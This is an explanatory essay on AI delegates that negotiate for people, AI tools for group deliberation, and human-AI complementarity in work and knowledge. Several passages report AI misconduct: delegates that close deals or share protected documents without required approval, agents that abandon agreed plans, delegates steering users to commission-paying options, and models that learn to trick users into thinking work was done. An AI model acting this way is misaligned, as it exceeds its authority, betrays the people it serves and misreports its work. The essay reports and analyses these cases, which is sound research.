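The opponent was harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the loss from disclosure is close to a worst case. All the scenarios were synthetic, and Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The tests left out the strongest commercial models, which might do much better. However, the benchmark didn't count limits that a delegate revealed indirectly, through a paraphrase or a pattern of offers.

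### When to ask

A delegate needs to ask its principal often enough to avoid doing things they would have forbidden, but if it asks about everything, it is no more useful than a slow adviser. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten models make this choice. Each of its 156 scenarios describes an instruction and a possible action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios are meant to differ in only one respect. For example, after a request to clean up a downloads folder, the model might move a file to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

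Three computer science students also chose a response to each scenario, and the ten models matched the majority choice 51 to 73 per cent of the time. This agreement is a poor measure of judgment, because a crude keyword rule reached 69 per cent, higher than eight of the models, even though its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The students agreed with one another only moderately.

Every model asked for permission less often when it carried out a task with software tools than when it judged an action someone else had proposed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgments, but asked in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The cause isn't clear, because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the judging test listed asking for permission as an option, which may have reminded the models to do it. Still, a developer who only tests how a model judges proposed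 actions could badly overestimate how often it will check with its user.

The same study found that models follow explicit rules very well, with three scoring between 97 and 100 per cent when a written policy settled the answer. So the tenant should give her delegate the figures £700 and £900 instead of telling it to get a fair deal. Written limits aren't always enough, though. Liu's models also had them, but made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations. Those models were mostly weaker, and they had to keep to the limits through several rounds of pressure. For the most important limits, a program that blocks forbidden actions is safer than an instruction.

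### Two delegates that can't keep a plan

Two delegates can fail to make a good deal even when each could work one out alone. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of AI agents share a stock of resources. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations, such as three units of wood and two of stone. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then bought separately. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any resource, both got nothing. The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only problems that each model could solve by itself with full information.

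In rounds where the agents' goals conflicted most, talking to each other raised their joint result from 18 to 63 per cent of the best possible. But they still overspent in 25 per cent of those rounds, and in 16 per cent of rounds overall.

Yao and colleagues describe four kinds of failure. Agents with no shared history had to start from scratch. Others stuck to an early proposal when a better one was available, or split resources equally although their projects needed different things. The fourth failure is the most worrying for a delegate: agents agreed on a plan and then bought something else, sometimes after apparently forgetting a split they had proposed themselves. An AI judge found an abandoned agreement in 42 per cent of the rounds with overspending.

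In another test with one pair of models, the researchers showed both agents all the details of each other's projects. Overspending fell from 12 to 8 per cent, but the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. Agents also became twice as likely to repeat a mediocre plan. So even if bargaining were free and everyone were honest, the residents and the firm could still lose the £50 that a deal would be worth.

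The study tested small or older models in a stylised game, and its AI judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. People break agreements too, but the study has no human pairs for comparison.

### Promising to act on values

Edelman and colleagues propose that AI agents commit to values as well as to terms, which is one use of their thick models of value. Suppose the firm agrees to stop its machine at 8pm, then later buys a silent one that shakes the floors all night. The agreement doesn't mention vibration, so the firm has kept to its terms. If its delegate had also committed to letting the residents sleep, the new machine would clearly break that commitment, even though nobody had thought of vibration.

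However, a dishonest agent can make the same commitment. Residents can check its record, but it could keep twenty promises worth £1 each and then break one worth £100. Its statements about its values aren't reliable either, because models often act differently from how they say they would.

A deposit held by a third party would help. If the firm gains £100 by breaking its promise and the residents can prove it half the time, the deposit has to be more than £200. But a broad promise is harder to judge than a narrow one. A meter can show whether a machine was running at 9pm, while someone has to decide whether the firm "let people sleep". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has AI agents negotiate contracts that range from formal to natural language, which could help show how much precision is worth giving up. Edelman and colleagues list false claims of principle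 and ways to check an AI negotiator's integrity as open research questions, and offer no test results.

### Loyalty and the law

The law already has rules for people who act for others. Liu takes five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Several legal scholars have argued that AI agents should have similar duties. LoyaltyEval, a 2025 project that Liu describes, turned legal sources into a handbook of loyalty rules and tested whether a language model could spot violations in invented cases. DelegationBench suggests that spotting a violation is easier than avoiding one during a negotiation.

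A delegate should not do everything its user asks. If the tenant broke a window and wants her delegate to claim that it was already broken, the delegate should refuse. In Krier's scheme, the law sets the outer limits on what a delegate may do, the provider's terms of service set further limits within the law, and the delegate serves its user within both.

Delegates that follow the law would protect well against fraud, but they could also strengthen a government that people no longer control. If a government bans strikes, every law-following delegate will refuse to help organise one, whereas union officials have sometimes organised strikes despite a ban. A reasonable compromise might be for delegates to refuse to help with violence or fraud but still help people protest against a law, although somebody would have to decide where to draw the line.

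A more immediate problem is that a delegate's provider can profit from choices that cost the user money. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well. One costs £100, and the other costs £110 and pays the provider a £15 commission. If the delegate books the second, the provider gains £15 and the traveller loses £10, but she sees only a confirmed booking.

Krier expects competition to solve this, because users can easily switch and will abandon disloyal agents, but this only works if users notice the disloyalty. Liu cites trials by Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of its employees. Better models got different prices, but the users didn't notice. Switching could also be hard once a delegate has spent years learning what a user wants, unless the user can transfer that profile to the new delegate. A legal duty of loyalty would help more if it applied to the provider, which has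 money to pay damages, and banned undisclosed commissions. Neither SovereignNegotiation-Bench nor DelegationBench tests a delegate whose provider has something to gain.

### Who has the better delegate

In the noise example, the firm and the residents have £45 to divide. If their delegates are equally good and split it evenly, each resident gains 45p. If the firm's delegate is good enough to get 90 per cent of the £45, each resident gains 9p. The residents are still better off than without a deal, but if the same thing happens in every negotiation, nearly all the benefit of easier bargaining goes to firms.

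Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic delegates, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, or give people vouchers to buy their own. He also expects delegates to become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a delegate's value in a negotiation depends on how it compares with the other side's delegate, whereas a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has.

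Large organisations also have more reason to pay for a good delegate. An insurer that saves £10 on each of a million claims gains £10 million a year, so it could profitably spend £5 million on a better negotiator, while a customer who makes one claim would gain only £10 from having one. Customers could close much of this gap by pooling their money to share a delegate, or by supporting rules that limit what insurers can negotiate over. Buying a larger model might not help much, since Liu found no significant link between size and fidelity within the two model families that allowed a comparison.

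### Whether the person still has influence

Suppose a woman's delegate claims her refunds, chooses her energy supplier and comments on planning proposals, all based on what it has learned about her. She likes the results and never checks them. Whether she still has influence depends on whether the delegate adjusts when she changes her mind. If she tells it that she now cares more about the forest than about new jobs, and its next comment to the council reflects that, she has influence even if she doesn't read the comment. If it keeps following her old habits, she has little control over what it does for her, even if the service is good.

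An auditor could test this by having users change an instruction and checking whether the delegate's actions change. The auditor would also need to check whether the institution responds.

Users can't realistically approve every decision their delegates make. A user who spends three minutes on each of 200 daily proposals would need ten hours a day. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, a short period in which the user can cancel what the delegate has done. This would work well for a rental deposit. But if firms' agents prefer partners whose answers are final, people who keep a veto will lose deals and face the same pressure to give up control as firms that automate.

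People could also lose influence together if many rely on one provider. Suppose 30 of the 50 residents use the same company's delegate, and the street decides by majority whether to sell its right to quiet. The company releases an update that makes its delegates slightly more likely to accept cash. All 30 delegates vote to sell, and the machine starts up even though no resident has changed their mind.

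## AI tools for collective decisions

Before voting on whether to sell their right to quiet, the fifty residents could try to agree on what they want. Reaching agreement takes time and gets harder as more people join, so researchers have built AI tools that help groups make decisions.

Suppose a council has to decide what to do with an empty site. It might look for common ground, meaning one statement that most residents can accept, or for a short list of statements that fairly represents residents' opinions, including conflicting ones. If a developer's AI agents file plans faster than the council can consult anyone, the council might want to predict what residents would approve.

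A tool that is good at one of these tasks can be bad at another. For example, the statement "The site should benefit local families" might win wide agreement, but it would hide that half the town wants flats and the other half a park.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for common ground. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people:

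1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the statements.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Its voting rule keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
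5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other.

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

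That is a fairly small lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better than the machine. The machine's statements were also longer, although participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Speed may be the bigger advantage, since the machine produced statements in seconds while the human mediators took minutes.

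Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, participants ranked revisions based on their criticisms above revisions that ignored those criticisms.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but not in groups that only read one another's opinions. However, views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation rather than AI.

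The statements represented minorities reasonably well. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions got 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. But people still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, considered nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion, but this doesn't rule out a small effect. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and no institution had agreed to act on its conclusions.

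### After the first trial

As of October 2026, no independent replication seems to have appeared. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss how the machine might work with much larger groups. They worry that a statement written to please a thousand people could be bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions in it.

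Their most promising idea is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People can check the statements at every stage. But the seating could change the outcome. If a simple majority decided at every stage, a view could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, which is 216 of the 1,000 residents. Seating people at random would make this very unlikely, and the machine doesn't use a simple majority. Anyone who adopts this design should still test how it treats views that are concentrated at a few tables.

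Field trials of related tools have started. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British project that doesn't use the Habermas Machine. More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, said what would matter most to them if they needed care. Then 41 residents, chosen at random to reflect the local population, discussed adult social care online. Several disliked the audio-only discussions and wanted to see each other. The trial was still under way in January 2026.

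People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants judged descriptions of what AI would do and didn't see any statements it had written, so a good experience might change their minds.

Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, voting rule and target builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. A system that rewards endorsement does not reward continuing an argument, even if the losing side is right and needs another month to persuade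 people.

The machine also doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so if all five people in a group believe the same false statistic, the group statement may well repeat it. Participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them, which brings back the problems of delegates.

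### Choosing statements in proportion

Generative social choice is a method for choosing a representative list of statements. It works like electing a small committee, except that the candidates are all the statements anyone could write. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to propose statements that a group of a given size would rate highly, and to predict how each person would rate any statement, based on their survey answers.

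Suppose ten residents can send two statements about the empty site to the council. They rate each statement from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Five residents, including George | Fay | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Build flats" | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Build flats with shops" | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| "Make a park" | 0 | 5 | 6 |

If everybody votes for each statement they rate at 4 or more, both statements about flats get six votes and the one about the park gets five. The 60 per cent majority therefore takes both places, and the other four residents get none.

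The method instead guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With ten people and two places, each statement has to represent five people. The guarantee forbids any outcome in which five or more people all rate some statement at or above a certain level but are each assigned a statement they rate below it. Fay and the four park supporters all rate the park at 5 or more and everything else at 4 or less. A list with only flats would assign each of them a statement they rate below 5, so the guarantee rules it out.

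To meet the guarantee, the method first picks the statement whose fifth-highest rating is highest. "Build flats" wins because five people rate it 6. The method assigns those five people to it, then picks the statement whose lowest rating among the other five is highest. The park takes the second place, with Fay's 5 as its lowest rating in that group.

This protection depends on Fay's support for the park. If she agreed with the five flat supporters about everything, only four people would want the park, and the guarantee would allow statements for flats to take both places. The second statement would have to suit the four park supporters and one flat supporter, so a vague statement that all five rated 1 would beat a statement for the park that four people love and one rates 0. With three places, a group would need only four members, so the guarantee would cover the park supporters again.

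The assignment also stops small groups from getting too much space. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one statement for each opinion would give both equal prominence. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice* (a sequel with the same main title), measure space by text length, so the nine people are entitled to nine-tenths of the text.

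### When the predictions are wrong

The original guarantee assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 Americans' views about abortion. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and when two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 per cent of the time.

An error of one point in a predicted rating can prevent a statement supporting the park from being chosen. Suppose the model predicts that Fay and George both rate "Build flats" at 5, when their true ratings are 4 and 6. They tie for the last place in the group that supports flats. If the software gives that place to Fay, the second statement has to suit George and the four park supporters. George rates the park 0, so a vague statement could win again.

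Boehmer and colleagues calculated that if each predicted rating is off by at most β points, and the model's proposed statements can fall short by up to δ points, the guarantee has to allow a gap of 2β + δ points between what a group wanted and what its members got. With β = 1 and δ = 0, the gap is two points. Fay loses only one point if she gets flats instead of the park, so the guarantee no longer rules out a list with only flats. The researchers also proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller gap with predictions this inaccurate.

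Poor proposals weaken the guarantee too. If the model's statements attract only 80 per cent as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group needs 1.25 times as many members to have a claim. In the example, the group would need seven people instead of five.

β has to cover the worst prediction, so it may be well above GPT-4o's average error of 0.93. If some predictions were off by three points, the tolerated gap would be six points, which is the whole scale, and the guarantee would protect nobody. Boehmer and colleagues found in simulations that results are usually better than the worst case, but people who count on this are relying on tests rather than the proof.

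In their main test with people, Fish and colleagues produced five statements on abortion policy and showed them to 100 new participants, who were matched to the statements in groups of 20. Eighty-four participants said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. However, the statements described opinions, and nobody had to choose a policy from them.

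The sequel's evidence is weaker. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods in both cases, but GPT-4o did the scoring. GPT-4o predicted ratings one way to build the lists and another way to score them. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, so at least one set must have been a poor guide to what people thought.

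### Letting the public write a model's rules

In constitutional AI, a language model uses its constitution to judge its own answers during training, replacing some of the work of human raters. The developer normally writes the constitution, but Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers then selected rules with wide support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.

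Anthropic, which ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, trained one model on this public constitution and another on its own constitution. The public model showed less bias than the other on tests covering nine social characteristics, and did about as well on language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

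So public input didn't make the model worse, but these tests didn't show that it followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers hadn't yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle. Some of the rules would also be hard to follow. Edelman and colleagues give the example of "The AI should be fun", which offers little guidance to a model answering a question about cancer.

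*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises constitutions because the public can read and debate them, which is much harder to do with thousands of raters' private choices. But it warns that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. A rule that matters greatly to deaf users, for example, could fail because most participants have never thought about it.

Public input has affected at least one widely used AI system. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and the participants could not make it keep that principle or accept the others.

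### Predicting what people would approve

Edelman and colleagues describe a company whose AI system secures permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. A regulator that took a year to consult them would respond too late. An AI regulator could answer in seconds by predicting what the public would approve, for example with the methods of generative social choice. But the researchers object that such predictions lack accountability and assume that people's views don't change.

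Before the assembly on asylum, a regulator relying on participants' views would have predicted 39 per cent support for easier entry and rejected it. After deliberation lasting only about 15 minutes per question, 51 per cent were in favour. Even a perfect record of participants' earlier opinions would have led the regulator to the wrong answer, because they hadn't yet discussed the question.

Mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out. Suppose 5,200 of a town's 10,000 residents oppose a project and 4,800 support it. If the AI system misjudges 13 per cent of each side, it will still count 5,148 opponents. But if it misjudges 10 per cent of opponents and only 5 per cent of supporters, it will count 4,920 and approve the project.

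Uneven errors like these are realistic. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that a British government tool for sorting consultation responses was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Officials review the themes the tool finds, which may catch many of these errors, but a regulator that acts within seconds would have no time for that.

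A prediction system also gives people something new to manipulate. A developer's AI agent could describe the same project in 1,000 ways and submit whichever description the system approves. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, about ten will be. Opponents could flood the record of public opinion with comments written by AI. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British tool that already uses AI to help people object to planning applications. It quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz, who suggests allowing each citizen only one contribution.

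Whoever words the question can also influence the outcome. Residents might approve of "400 new homes" and reject "demolishing Elm Street", although both describe the same project. Asking residents for fresh consent doesn't prevent this form of agenda control, but it at least lets them complain about the question or propose a different one. If the AI system only simulates their answers, they may never find out what the question was.

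Accountability is the hardest problem to fix. Voters can remove a councillor who misjudges what they want, but an AI system loses nothing when it is wrong, and the officials who bought it can blame the software. Edelman and colleagues want AI representatives to justify their decisions in terms of people's values, perhaps using moral graphs. This would make mistakes easier to find, but people would still need the power to reverse them.

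Using predictions to delay decisions would be safer than using them to approve decisions. An AI regulator that wrongly suspends a permit for a month only delays the developer, but if it wrongly approves one, people may lose their homes. The suspension would also give residents time to decide for themselves, although Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that wait for human decisions could struggle to compete.

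There may also be less need for prediction, because asking a random sample is fast. Suppose a council receives 50 applications every working day, or about 12,500 a year, and asks 100 random residents about each. Each result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to catch clear opposition. Each person would get 125 questions a year in a town of 10,000, which is a lot, but only about one in a city of a million. The council could then save longer deliberation for close results and the most important cases.

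### Which tools have changed a decision

Neither the Habermas Machine nor generative social choice seems to have changed a binding decision. In experiments, people liked the statements these tools produced or felt represented by them, but a council can ignore a statement that everyone endorses. An AI regulator that approves or rejects permits based on predicted consent is still only a proposal.

Polis has the best record. Boehmer and colleagues note that governments have used it for national policymaking in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere. In 2015, Taiwan used it in a consultation about Uber, and the government's later ride-hailing rules reflected several points participants had agreed on. The consultation didn't bind the government, which might have written similar rules anyway. At the time, Polis applied statistics to participants' votes, so this case is not evidence about language models.

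Governments use language models to process consultations. According to Stokel-Walker, British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water sector reform. The government said the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Computer Weekly reports that the transport department's tool has helped officials analyse responses on a national transport strategy and on the rules for booking driving tests. The consultations concerned real decisions, but neither account identifies a decision that changed because of the tool.

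Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a study of 50 projects in 22 countries. In Cambridge, AI roughly halved the time needed to analyse a consultation, and in Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation through Polis. These figures measure time saved and participation, but not whether the consultations influenced decisions.

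Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that AI-assisted consultation should be clearly connected to consequential decisions, and that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest it. A council could create that connection with a rule requiring it to either adopt any proposal endorsed by, say, 70 per cent of a randomly selected panel or put the proposal to a public vote. Even without such a rule, it could publish a draft decision before each consultation and the final decision afterwards, so residents could see what changed.

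## Complementary AI and markets that reward human benefit

A council has more reason to listen to residents whose work it needs, so keeping people's work valuable is another way to preserve their influence. Whether their work stays valuable depends partly on what kind of AI developers build and what customers pay for.

AI is complementary to a person's work if the work becomes more valuable as the AI improves, and substitutive if the work becomes less valuable. Suppose a surveyor inspects two houses a day for £150 each. If a better AI system writes her reports, she can inspect three and earn £450 instead of £300. But if the AI system can inspect houses itself from drone footage for £20, hardly anyone will pay her £150.

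An AI system can complement individual workers while replacing others in the same profession. Suppose a city needs 60 inspections a day and employs 30 surveyors, who each do two. If AI lets each surveyor do three, the city needs only 20, and ten lose their jobs. Fewer will lose their jobs if inspections become cheaper and people order more of them. A measure of how much AI helps its users can therefore miss its effect on the workers it replaces.

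### Scoring a person and an AI together

Benchmarks usually test an AI system alone and compare its score with a person's. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this steers developers towards replacing people, because developers improve what benchmarks measure. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The name comes from centaur chess, where a person and a chess program play as a team.

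According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, such a test has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI system can see and do, and how to score the result. The lab writes the result as a production function:

Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The test should report performance for the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the team, f(K, L).

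Suppose a person scores 40 alone, an AI system scores 60 alone, and together they score 75. An ordinary benchmark would record only the 60. If the team had scored 55, it would have done better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, uses "augmentation" when a team beats the person alone and reserves "synergy" for teams that also beat the AI alone.

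Even synergy doesn't show that AI is complementary in the economic sense. Suppose the next version of the AI scores 85 alone and 90 with the person. The team has improved and still beats either one alone, but the person now adds 5 points instead of 15. A developer could top a leaderboard of team scores by making the person nearly unnecessary. To avoid rewarding this, the leaderboard would have to show how much a person's time adds with each new model. The Stanford lab's proposal includes such a figure, the change in performance per extra minute of human time.

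The AI model that does best when tested alone can also be the wrong one for a human-AI team. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which maximizing an AI system's accuracy sometimes made the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

The main obstacle is cost. Suppose a benchmark has 450 programming tasks that take 45 minutes each, and programmers cost £40 an hour. One run costs £13,500, and a developer who tests ten versions a week would spend £135,000 a week. Studies with people also need ethics approval and recruitment, and participants who have seen a task can't attempt it afresh with the next version. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues suggest testing most versions on their own or with simulated users, and testing with real people only when a system is close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably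 show too little of real people's fatigue, bias and variety.

Raymond D points out that training is also a problem, because it is harder to train a model to ask questions when appropriate than to train it to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted.

Developers may not pay for these tests voluntarily, since customers who want to replace staff have no use for a team score. A large buyer that plans to keep its staff, such as a health service, has more reason to demand a team score. Researchers could lower the cost of testing by sharing a platform. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

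### What teams have achieved

One of the clearest successes is in programming. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 computer science students and recent graduates each attempt two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They solved 19 per cent alone (17 of 90) and 31 per cent with the assistant (28 of 90). The best AI system working alone solved 0.67 per cent. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed.

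The AI's score is so low partly because the researchers kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5 per cent of the examples and other leading models at most 10 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that AI helped these programmers, but because of this selection it greatly exaggerates how much people add to AI in ordinary programming. The models date from July 2025 or earlier, and Luo and colleagues expect later ones to solve some of the tasks without help.

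The largest recent test was less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people voting together were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the people were right and Claude was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

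The researchers couldn't get close to that figure. In one approach, they showed people three possible answers from Claude, with reasons, in random order. In another, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and left the ones it was unsure of to the person. Both made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes:

| | Accuracy without help when the AI was wrong | Accuracy with help when the AI was wrong |
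|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Claude | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split up by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points on the questions the AI got right, so the overall averages barely changed. People seem to have adopted the AI's view whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also tried collecting the answers separately and using software to choose between them. Across 260 versions, this averaged 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two sources, even when the researchers picked the best selection rule after seeing the results.

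The raters were online workers rather than specialists, and the researchers didn't design the comparison to prove that the help caused the change. They also chose questions that AI often got wrong, so the possible gain of almost 13 points is probably larger than in everyday use. Still, a second AI system would not easily supply this gain. On the test questions, a perfect choice between Claude and Gemini would have scored 75 per cent, compared with 78 or 79 for either of them paired with people.

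### Personal advice and shared knowledge

AI can also reduce the value of people's work by giving them less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge is about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The model makes five main assumptions:

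1. Good decisions need both kinds, and context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
2. Learning produces both at once. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps her patient and adds a little to medicine.
3. She ignores the addition to medicine when deciding how hard to work, because her own share of it is tiny.
4. AI agents supply only context-specific knowledge.
5. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

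When AI gives accurate advice, doctors gain less from working through cases themselves. They put in less effort, so medicine advances less. The next generation of doctors inherits less general knowledge, which makes their effort less useful, so they put in even less.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's estimates. If X is the current stock, c is what people's learning adds and d is how much the world changes, the next generation's stock is:

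X′ = 1 / (1/(X + c) + d)

Suppose X is 5, c is 5 and d is 0.1. Learning raises the stock to 10, and change in the world brings it back to 5, so it stays constant. If AI reduces what people add from 5 to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next generation and 3.8 in the one after, then settles at about 3.6. This calculation holds c at 2, but in the model c keeps falling because people learn less when there is less general knowledge to build on.

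How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level that is still above zero. If it is above 4 and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. If it is above 4 but the AI is less accurate, a community can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it.

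An elasticity of 4 is very high: if the reward for an extra hour of study halved, people would study 94 per cent less. That is hard to believe of doctors, who have to pass exams, though it is more plausible for people who answer strangers' programming questions for fun. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, although their result depends on it. Full collapse at a finite level of accuracy therefore seems unlikely in most professions, but the slower erosion doesn't require such an extreme reaction.

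Erosion could still leave people worse off. In the model, making AI more accurate raises people's long-run welfare up to a point and then lowers it, even when the elasticity is low. This result depends on a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own situation.

The evidence that this is happening is limited. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. They may also be using the time they save to produce other public knowledge, and if most people did that, the mechanism would fail.

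The model's assumptions are also disputable. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that its generations never overlap, so the old cannot teach the young. AI may also add to general knowledge directly, as it has by helping scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but that their other conclusions still hold unless AI can fully replace human discovery. But human influence also depends on who holds the knowledge. If AI systems kept medicine advancing while doctors stopped learning it, patients might do very well, but fewer people could tell whether a hospital's AI was serving patients' interests.

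Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that would temporarily ban AI agents while general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap their accuracy. A health minister would probably struggle to justify making doctors' AI less accurate than it could be, and Kallel and El Louadi call the remedy politically infeasible.

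Sharing what people learn is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare. A government could fund public databases of solved cases or pay experts to write up what they find. But the benefits diminish quickly. In very large communities, how accurate AI can become without undermining general knowledge grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so doubling that accuracy would mean going from a thousand people to a million. The method of sharing matters too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that learning gets worse in at least one respect when a single global AI system replaces specialised ones that pool knowledge on particular topics.

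A third option is to change what the AI does. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a related model, counts AI as substitutive only when it does the reasoning for people, not when it acts as a tutor or checker that makes them reason for themselves. A study by Chen and Chan, described by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this distinction. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their writing. Experts did worse when the model wrote the content instead, though people with deadlines may still prefer to use it that way.

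### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already replacing people, it may be replacing beginners first, because their tasks are often the simplest. The best-known evidence comes from the "Canaries" study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In their August 2026 update, they report no widespread displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

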